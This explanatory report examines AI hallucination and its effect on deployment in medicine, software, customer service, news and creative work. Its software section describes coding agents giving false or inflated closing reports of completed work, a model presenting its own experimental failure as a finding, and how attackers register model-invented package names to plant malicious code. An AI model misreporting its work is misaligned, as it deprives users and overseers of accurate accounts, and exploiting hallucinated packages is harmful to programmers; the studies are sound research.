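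Doses can be looked up in references, and giving those references to the model helps a lot. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a system that looks for problems in prescriptions doctors have already written. It hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions (19.7%), and 19 of those hallucinations were wrong advice about the dose. When given drug information, it hallucinated on 10 (4.7%), mostly about interactions between several drugs.

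Experts sometimes disagree about whether a wrong dose is a hallucination. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, the model repeatedly suggested giving cancer patients the bone drug zoledronic acid every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis but not for cancer. Three of four experts called the suggestion incorrect, and one called it a hallucination. Cancer guidelines are the standard for a cancer clinic, so a claim that they recommend this schedule is false and should count as a hallucination.

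Billing codes are the easiest of these outputs to check by machine. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* tested GPT-5 on assigning codes to reports of brain tumour operations, and distinguished nonexistent codes from real codes used wrongly. The number of hallucinations ranged from 2 to 105 across five set-ups, and was far lower when the model received more context. Software can immediately reject a code that is not in the catalogue. But a real code for a more expensive operation passes that check, and the insurer may pay the claim and demand the money back a year later.

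### Accurate diagnosis and invented facts

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents propose diagnoses, order tests and argue over the results, like a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, gives the number of hard cases as 304 and cites TechCrunch's objection that such cases would normally go to specialists or teams, whom the study did not include. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study used simulated cases and did not establish what happens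 to patients.

This is a large lead, and the objection about specialists reduces it only for patients who can see one. But the score counts only final diagnoses, and a system can reach the right diagnosis while also stating something false. Several pieces of evidence usually support a diagnosis, so one invented detail may not change it. Suppose a system correctly identifies a heart attack from the symptoms, an ECG and a blood test, but its summary also lists an aspirin allergy that nobody mentioned. The system would get full marks for the diagnosis, but the patient might not be given aspirin, a standard early treatment.

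*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* measured how often another system's agents made up patient statements and measurements, and how often these fabrications affected the diagnosis. In the best version of the system, the agents made something up in 205 of 214 simulated cases. A second model blocked most of the fabrications, and those that got through affected the diagnosis in 77 cases. In the other 128 cases with fabrications, the diagnosis was unaffected. This system was much weaker than Microsoft's MAI-DxO, so little can be inferred from its rates about MAI-DxO's, but a better system would also make things up in some cases without affecting the diagnosis.

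Whether a system can work unattended may still depend on whether it invents facts, because people are less likely to recheck a recorded fact than a diagnosis. Doctors treat an early diagnosis as provisional and revise it when the treatment fails or a new test contradicts it, but few people retest a recorded allergy or repeat an examination recorded as done. A clinician who is present can ask the patient about the allergy in a few seconds, but when the system works unattended, the false entry goes straight into the treatment plan. A hospital therefore needs a separate rate for material hallucinations in everything the system writes, because the 83% accuracy figure doesn't measure them.

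Rejecting the system for this reason would be a mistake. If the emergency results held for real patients, a hospital that refused to use it would give up about 33 correct diagnoses in every hundred such cases. The hospital can have the system suggest diagnoses and tests, require it to link every finding it relies on to the record, and leave the treatment decision to a clinician. According to Park, Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could measure invented findings as well as correct diagnoses.

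### What regulators require

Regulators generally classify medical software by its intended purpose. Software sold for diagnosing disease is normally a medical device in the UK and the EU, and its maker has to show that it is safe. A tool sold for writing notes, such as an AI scribe, may fall outside the definition, even though doctors will prescribe from those notes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

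In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on the software. That exclusion would not cover a diagnostic system working alone.

Professional rules make clinicians responsible for their notes. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to keep clear and accurate records, and a doctor who signs a scribe's draft makes it her record. Lawyers have a similar duty to verify their briefs, but the doctor's duty is more weakly enforced because no opponent checks the note. It also depends on doctors reading drafts closely, which they may stop doing after hundreds of good ones. Regulators' distinction between tools that write and tools that diagnose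 is hard to defend for an allergy field, where a scribe's mistake can change treatment as much as a diagnostic tool's can.

### One false allergy, copied forward

Suppose the patient with chest pain in the audit by Fox and colleagues were real. The patient's answer is inaudible to the scribe, which records an aspirin allergy, and the doctor signs the note. The error is easy to find at that point, because the doctor heard the answer and the patient is still in the building.

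In June a nurse reviews the patient's medicines. Her scribe has access to the record, so it copies the allergy into the new note. The note matches its source, so an automatic check against the record would pass it. In September the doctor refers the patient to a heart specialist, and the hospital enters the allergy from the referral letter into its own system. Three documents now list the allergy, which looks like confirmation, although all three come from one inaudible answer. In December the patient arrives by ambulance with a heart attack, too ill to talk. The emergency team sees the allergy in the hospital's system and withholds aspirin.

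Clinicians copied text from one note to the next before they had AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 54 to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. But an AI scribe can add false entries to the text that gets copied, and these accumulate. Suppose a clinic's scribe adds ten false allergies a year, and each year staff find and remove a fifth of those in the records. An audit of this year's new notes would find only ten, but the number in the records would climb towards 50, the level at which staff remove ten a year, as many as the scribe adds.

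The opposite error can happen the same way and do more harm. MDedge quotes the co-founder of a clinical AI firm who had seen summaries that listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. A doctor who believes such an entry may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

A record system can make both errors easier to catch by requiring a source, a date and a reaction for every allergy. An entry such as "Aspirin, reported by patient, hives, 2019" gives the next reader details to ask about, and a scribe should be able to enter "not established" when there is no answer. The revised instructions in the study by Asgari and colleagues required the model always to document whether the patient had drug allergies, but allowed it to write that the subject never came up. The clinician can also read the allergies back before the patient leaves. If the patient corrects the entry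 only in October, someone has to change the March note, the June note and the hospital's list, and the hospital won't know about the correction unless the clinic sends it.

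## Software, customer service, journalism and creative writing

Programmers catch many hallucinations easily, because a program that calls a nonexistent function usually stops within seconds with an error message that identifies the line. A false allergy in a patient's record, by contrast, can go unnoticed for years. Travellers who ask an airline's chatbot about refunds have no similar test, and neither do readers who ask a chatbot for the news. Novelists may find some of a model's inventions useful.

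### Invented software packages

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish. A programmer installs a package by typing its name, which downloads it from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload to these registries. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and the programmer looks for another.

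Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They gave coding requests to 16 models from early 2024 or before, collected 576,000 code samples, and checked every recommended package against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for nonexistent packages. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

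An attacker can ask common coding questions of the same models that programmers use, note which nonexistent packages they recommend, and upload malicious code under one of those names. Because the package now exists, a programmer who follows the model's advice gets no error message and can't catch the mistake by looking the name up in the registry. Installing the package can then run the attacker's code.

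The attack works best with names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and repeated each ten times. The invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a harmless trial by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". Lanyado registered the name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, though some were probably automated.

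Newer models can still treat nonexistent software packages as real. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 16 of 17 models did so when a user on a deadline asked for the npm package "dotenv-vault-lite". MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives a programmer a reason not to check. These requests contained a false premise, so they don't show how often models invent packages unprompted. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended, and 11.5% with retrieval. Wrongly counting tools that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the first figure to 32.3%.

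A second model is better at catching invented package names than at checking many other tasks. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, so a model from another developer would seldom invent the same one. A firm can also let its software install only packages on an approved list, and have a programmer investigate each new package before adding it to the list.

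### What tests miss

Code can also run without errors but fail to do what its author claims. In one case, a coding agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious security findings. The page still requested only 100 results, so the new default had no effect. Nothing crashed, because every part of the program ran as written.

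When a coding agent works alone for an hour, its closing report may be the only account of the work that the programmer reads. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between programmers and agents, and compared 435 closing reports with logs of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported. They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

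Many of the false claims appeared alongside tests that had passed. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository, so the requested update never arrived. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with and assured the user that startup would not hang, but it hung on the user's first try. A third reported a website as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version.

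These false claims tend to cluster in the same reports. Yang and colleagues tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, or about six per report, and the detector's published scores imply that roughly a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. If the unfaithful claims had been spread at random, nearly three quarters of the reports would have contained at least one, but only about half that share did. A programmer who finds one false claim in a report has good reason to check the others.

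Coding agents' reports of success need more checking than their reports of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. In two of its task types, the agents made claims that the record did not support in nine final reports, and in all nine they said the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. In a third task type, the resulting agents made false claims about their own work in 13 of 33 runs.

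A false report is usually quick to correct once a user notices it. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, correction took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and any harm done before they noticed.

Automatic checks can find many of these errors because the agent's actions are logged. Yang and colleagues' detector uses GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to find any, and it raised fewer false alarms. They also warn that if a judge scoring agents during training gives credit for a confident closing statement without checking the log, the agents may learn to overstate their success.

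### Customer service

AI support agents can mislead customers in the same way. If an agent falsely reports issuing a refund, the customer has no log to check and may wait two weeks before asking again. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Advani that looked for false claims of success in tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. In real support chats, usually no employee reads the answer before the customer does, so this is unattended use.

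The best-known dispute over such an answer began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer.

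In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's, and had failed to take the reasonable care it owed customers to keep that information accurate. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another, and that customers should not have to check one part against another.

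Rivers awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but the calculation uses C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.)

There is little evidence that a language model was involved in the case, although trade press such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* presents it as one about AI hallucination. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may have been following a badly written script. The ruling would still apply to a language model, because Rivers held that it makes no difference whether information comes from a chatbot or a static page.

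A German court has since reached a similar result in a case about a cosmetic surgery clinic whose AI chatbot credited the clinic's two managing directors with specialist titles they did not hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making such statements, though the judgment was not yet final in June. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026).

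The error rate an airline can accept from a support chatbot depends on the question. Suppose that an employee's answer costs C$6 and a chatbot's C$0.50, and that employees misstate the facts in 1% of answers. If a wrong answer about fares does C$812 of harm, the break-even error rate for unattended use is 0.01 + 5.50/812, or about 1.7%. If a wrong answer about the opening hours of a baggage desk does C$20 of harm, the rate is 28.5%. The airline could let the chatbot answer questions about opening hours freely, and have it handle fare questions by quoting the policy page or passing the customer to an employee.

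A chatbot that misstates an airline's bereavement policy may mislead every customer who asks about it. A thousand claims like Moffatt's would cost the airline C$812,000.

Court cases can't show how often support chatbots get policies wrong, because few customers are as persistent as Moffatt, who kept a screenshot and spent months writing to the airline. Firms have the transcripts but little reason to publish an error rate. A firm can measure the rate privately by comparing a random sample of answers with the policies that applied on the day. The sample should include conversations that ended without a complaint, because a customer who believes a false answer may not complain.

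### News from AI assistants

AI assistants also answer questions about the news, and no editor checks their answers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey use chatbots for news.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced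 them.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other faults had similar thresholds. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant faults in 31% of answers, including claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, appeared in 20% of answers, and missing context was a significant problem in 14%. The journalists also looked for opinions presented as fact and for slanted wording attributed to their own organisations.

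The 45% includes omissions and missing links, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% for accuracy is closer to one, but it leaves out some hallucinations about sources. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

The ranking of the assistants depends on the measure. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. But not counting quotations, it had significant factual errors in 14% of its answers, compared with 16 to 20% for the others.

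The study is good evidence that the assistants of mid-2025 often misled readers about ordinary news questions. Its main weakness is that it didn't review journalists' articles the same way, so it can't show how much worse the assistants were. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for readers, but they still reported an improvement. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

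The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, but a Stanford team had by then run a related test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February, using questions the researchers wrote from each day's BBC News reports in six languages. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

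That figure comes from multiple-choice questions about single facts, so comparing it with the EBU's 45% would exaggerate the progress. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 79% for Hindi and about 90% for the other five. Most errors occurred because the chatbots failed to find the right article or answered from a different one. In one case, BBC Hindi gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot answered 10%, relying on an English-language site.

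Small mistakes in a question reduced accuracy far more. The researchers changed one detail in some questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Of the four leading models they tested this way, Grok 4 did best, with 70% correct, and GPT-5 did worst, with 19%. Readers often misremember such details, so this test may be closer to real use than the one with carefully worded questions.

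Not every difficult question has this effect. In August 2026, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A German court had ruled in June that Google is liable for its search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026) explain in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the argument that users can check the answers themselves, much as Rivers had in Moffatt's case.

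Readers are unlikely to check AI answers about the news, since some of the EBU's journalists needed several hours to work through a single one. In a BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of it contained errors, so news organisations can lose trust over mistakes they did not make.

A newsroom that uses a model itself is better able to catch errors. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 20% of people surveyed in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. If the summary is of the newsroom's own article, an editor can compare the two in a few minutes before publishing. An article that a model drafts from a reporter's notes takes more checking, because the editor has to compare it with the notes and recordings.

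### Invented references in paid advice

Publication can expose errors that a client missed. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The 237-page report cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed a quotation to a federal court judgment that did not contain it. Chris Rudge, who studies welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media, according to Newsday (2025).

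In a revised version of the report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI service. It wrote that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). The department also said that the substance of the review stood. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of its contract of about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Deloitte may be right about the findings, since a consultant can reach a sound conclusion and add poor references later. But clients use references to judge whether a conclusion is sound, and invented references make it look better supported than it is.

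Checking the references would have been cheap. If a report has 150 references and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 12.5 hours and costs A$2,500 at A$200 an hour. That is worth spending to avoid a refund of A$97,000 if the chance of having to pay it is above about 2.6%. Lawyers who face a typical fine for invented cases have a much weaker financial reason to check.

That chance may be smaller for private work. Rudge could read this report because the department had published it, but many consulting reports stay with the client, who may have hired consultants because it lacked the expertise itself. In November 2025 Fortune reported on fabricated research in another Deloitte report, this one for a government in Canada. Such errors may just be easier to find in work for public clients, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common they are in private advice.

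### Wanted invention

A novelist who asks a model for forty names of imaginary villages wants it to make things up, and she may raise the temperature to get stranger names. In programming, raising the temperature does harm. In the package study, 5.8% of the packages GPT-3.5 named in the main test did not exist, and the share rose to 31.8% at the model's highest temperature.

A story can still contain errors, because earlier chapters limit what can happen in later ones. Suppose a banker in a detective novel dies on Tuesday in chapter 3, and a model drafts a scene for chapter 20 in which a waiter serves him lunch on Wednesday. The reference for this task is the book so far and the author's notes, so the scene is false. If the waiter only claims to have served him, there may be no error, since characters can lie.

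A fiction author can fix a contradiction by changing the earlier text, which a paralegal can't do with a contract. If a dead banker turns up at lunch, she can decide that he faked his death and add a clue to chapter 3. But she has to notice the contradiction first, which is harder in a long manuscript that a model helped to write. Keeping a list of names, dates, injuries and deaths, and giving it to the model with each chapter, makes such errors less likely and easier to find. Most of the errors she misses lead to an annoyed reader and a correction in the next printing.

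Memoirs need a stricter standard than novels, although they often read like them. A model asked to turn an interview into a vivid scene may add the weather, a blue coat and a line of dialogue. Even the person interviewed may not catch these additions, because people reconstruct their memories, and she may sincerely believe that she owned a coat the model invented. The writer should mark every detail that isn't in the interview before showing her the draft.

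Advertisements often combine invented lines, such as "Mornings taste better here", with factual claims that can be checked, such as "made from 100% recycled plastic". The UK advertising code requires firms to hold evidence for objective claims before publishing them. A copywriter can give a language model a list of approved claims and let it write freely around them, then check that every number, ingredient, comparison and endorsement in the draft comes from the list. The check takes a few minutes, while a false claim on printed packaging may force the firm to destroy the whole batch.

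### The four kinds of work compared

| Work | Who checks | When an error shows | Who pays | Common uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The computer, if the code fails to run; otherwise tests, the programmer or a second model | In seconds for a missing function; perhaps after release for a wrong result or a false report of success | The firm, and its users if a fault or an attack reaches them | Writing and repairing code, increasingly through agents |
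| Customer service | Usually nobody before the customer reads the answer | When the customer acts on it, or never | The customer, and the firm if she complains successfully | Questions about policies, orders and refunds |
| Journalism and published reports | An editor or consultant before publication; only the reader when she asks an assistant | Soon after publication if an expert reads it; perhaps never in a private answer or report | Readers and clients, and publishers whose name is on the error | News summaries, answers to news questions, research for reports |
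| Creative writing | The author and editor, and the advertiser for factual claims | During revision, or when a reader or competitor notices | The author or advertiser, and customers misled by a false claim | Ideas, names, draft scenes and advertising copy |

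## Whether hallucination is what holds back deployment

Hallucination can hold back the use of a model in three ways. A firm may refuse to use the model for a task at all. It may use the model only for drafts that a person checks. Or it may find that its workers spend so long checking the model's output that they save little time over writing it themselves.

Suppose an office produces 300 contract summaries a month, and a paralegal needs an hour to write each one. If the office doesn't use a model because it fears false clauses, it spends 300 hours. If a model drafts the summaries and each check takes 20 minutes, it spends 100 hours. If each check means rereading the whole contract and takes 55 minutes, it spends 275 hours. The office would save all 300 hours only if nobody checked the drafts. Surveys of firms contain few signs that firms refuse outright to use models, and many more that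 they check the output.

### What firms say about inaccuracy

Inaccuracy is the harm from AI that firms report most often. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025 for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). Of the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI, 30% reported inaccuracy as a negative consequence they had experienced at least once in the past year. About half reported at least one negative consequence, so roughly three-fifths of that group reported inaccuracy. More organisations were working to reduce inaccuracy (54%) than any other risk.

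McKinsey's 30% figure counts organisations that had at least one error in a year from any kind of AI. It is not a hallucination rate, because a bad sales forecast counted as much as an invented clause. It also doesn't measure how many firms have been deterred from using AI by errors, because McKinsey asked this question only of organisations that use AI.

Firms that gain the most from AI also report more harm from it. In 2025, McKinsey classed 109 survey respondents as "high performers" because they credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's earnings and saw significant value in it. Their organisations had about twice as many uses of AI as the others, which alone could explain the extra harm. If 30% of ordinary firms have an incident, and each use carries the same independent risk, then 1 − 0.7² = 51% of firms with twice as many uses will have one. The high performers' extra reports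 mostly concerned intellectual property and regulation, and their organisations were still using AI despite the harm they reported.

Use has grown since. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the next edition of the survey, covered 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Among organisations that used it, 44% were expanding it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general refusal to use AI, though people who answer such surveys may be keener on it than most.

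Worry about risk seems to restrain firms more when a system can act on its own. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling AI agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty or technical limits. When asked which risks were highly relevant, 74% chose inaccuracy and 72% chose cybersecurity. These answers don't show how far hallucination, rather than other dangers, is the barrier, because a manager who fears that an agent will pay an invented invoice and one who fears that a criminal will trick it into paying a forged one would both answer "security and risk".

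About 8% of organisations in that survey reported an AI-related incident, compared with the 30% that reported harm from inaccuracy alone in 2025. The respondents were different, but the wording probably explains more of the gap. An "incident" sounds serious enough to write up, while a "negative consequence" may be as minor as spending an afternoon redoing a forecast.

### Time spent correcting output

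Much of the evidence on correction time comes from Workday, which sells AI software to employers. Workday's *Beyond Productivity* reports that rework cancels roughly 37% of the time AI saves, and that only 14% of employees consistently get a net benefit. According to HR Dive, Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 leaders and employees for it in November 2025, all at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Quartz reports that 85% of respondents said AI saved them one to seven hours a week.

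Someone who saves four hours a week and loses 37% of them to rework still keeps about two and a half hours, so the loss is large but no reason to give up the tool. The 14% figure looks much worse, but both figures can be right if most people gain time in some weeks and lose it in others.

It is unclear how much of the rework is due to hallucination. Workday's definition covers correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor output, so it includes fixing a dull paragraph or adding a missing section. But much of the time lost to hallucination is spent confirming statements that turn out to be true, and some respondents may not have counted that as rework. According to BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*, 77% of daily users review AI work at least as carefully as work by people. This is consistent with hallucination limiting models to drafts that people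 check.

People are also poor judges of how much time they save. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, but the misjudgement is a reason to be wary of any survey that asks people how many hours they have saved.

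In some firms the volume of checking is the problem. Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, describe a firm that mainly sells services such as audits and tax advice, where a small factual error can have large financial or regulatory consequences. They state that human checking does not scale to deployment across a whole enterprise.

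Whether that is right depends on what the firm wants from the model. If checking a summary takes a third as long as writing one, an office with enough people to write its summaries has enough to check them. It runs short of people when it wants the model to do work that nobody did before. Summarising an archive of 50,000 contracts would take almost 17,000 hours of checking at 20 minutes each, or about ten people for a year. Without the model, the office would have left the archive alone, so hallucination prevents a new use here but does not make any existing use worse.

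Shoeibi and colleagues recommend controls on models in tax and audit work, such as blocking claims that lack a source and having the model abstain if a document is missing, but do not propose keeping models out. Even in a business with much to lose from a false statement, the response has been to restrict how people use models.

### Insurance against model errors

Insurers have a strong reason to work out what model errors cost, and in 2025 they came to different conclusions. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (Financial Times, 2025) describes a new policy that the start-up Armilla developed and insurers at Lloyd's of London underwrite. It pays for legal claims after an AI tool makes a mistake, but only if the tool has performed worse than expected. If a chatbot gave correct information 95% of the time when the policy began and later fell to 85%, the policy could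 pay. The firm itself bears any losses from the original 5% of errors.

Six months later the same newspaper reported, in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025), that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one faulty model.

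Errors cost a firm more when its insurance excludes them. If a policy used to pay £90,000 of a £100,000 loss, an exclusion raises the firm's own cost per error from £10,000 to £100,000. In unattended use, the error rate that the saved labour can justify then falls to a tenth of what it was. But such exclusions also apply to other harms from AI, such as copyright infringement, so they are weak evidence that insurers fear hallucination in particular.

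### Work that falls short without a false statement

Tests on real assignments suggest that employers often could not use models' work even if its false statements were removed, which is evidence that hallucination is not the main thing wrong with it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and got one attempt without help.

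In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automation, since the criteria they missed may be the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these models' work if an employee had submitted it. For example, when Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read, a fault that involves no false statement.

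Another of their examples is closer to hallucination. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The finding counts as a hallucination because it was unsupported, but catching it took someone who understood the experiment. A checker who only compared the text with the data would have passed it, because 22% of the runs had in fact failed.

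In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch is a single small employer with exacting standards, so other employers might accept some of the work it rejected. But most of the faults it reported are failures of judgement, which a lower hallucination rate would not fix.

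Progress has been more encouraging in freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often an AI agent's work on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

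In 2025, agents mostly failed for reasons other than false statements. Of their failures, 45.6% involved work below professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. Current agents may fail differently, but Fable 5.2 succeeds at freelance projects about twice as often as Opus 5.5, despite being slightly more likely to give a wrong answer on the AA-Omniscience recall test when it lacks the right one. That test has little to do with freelance projects, so the comparison proves nothing by itself, but it is consistent with Astra for Law's results on the Harvey legal benchmark, where the system lost far more marks for incomplete work than for hallucination.

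A client who hires such an agent would still have to check everything it delivers, because the client can't tell from a 41% success rate which projects succeeded. This is true whether the failed projects have false statements, ugly designs or missing files.

### Cost, privacy, law and organisation

Some obstacles, such as the price of running models, would remain even if models never hallucinated. Tinkoff and colleagues found that AI operating costs had constrained use at 20% of the organisations that used AI. The share ranged from 12% in consumer goods and retail to 25% in technology. The price per token has fallen, but the number of tokens that firms use has risen faster. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify using for many tasks.

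Cost and hallucination are partly the same obstacle. A firm can often reduce false statements by paying for a stronger model, a second model to check the first, or ten answers instead of one. If it decides that a task isn't worth the expense, a survey will record cost as the barrier, even though a cheap model that made no errors would have removed that barrier.

Privacy can prevent deployment however accurate the model is. If a confidentiality agreement forbids an office to send a client's contract to an outside company, the office would need the client's permission or a model on its own computers. McKinsey's trust survey found that firms often recognise risks to privacy and intellectual property without acting on them, so some are probably using models where they shouldn't.

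The law can also require human involvement regardless of the error rate. Lawyers must verify their filings however reliable their software becomes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites bans on AI legal advice, and resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that they are safer than human drivers. Fear of errors is presumably one reason for such rules, so hallucination may still hold back deployment through laws that remain in force after models stop hallucinating.

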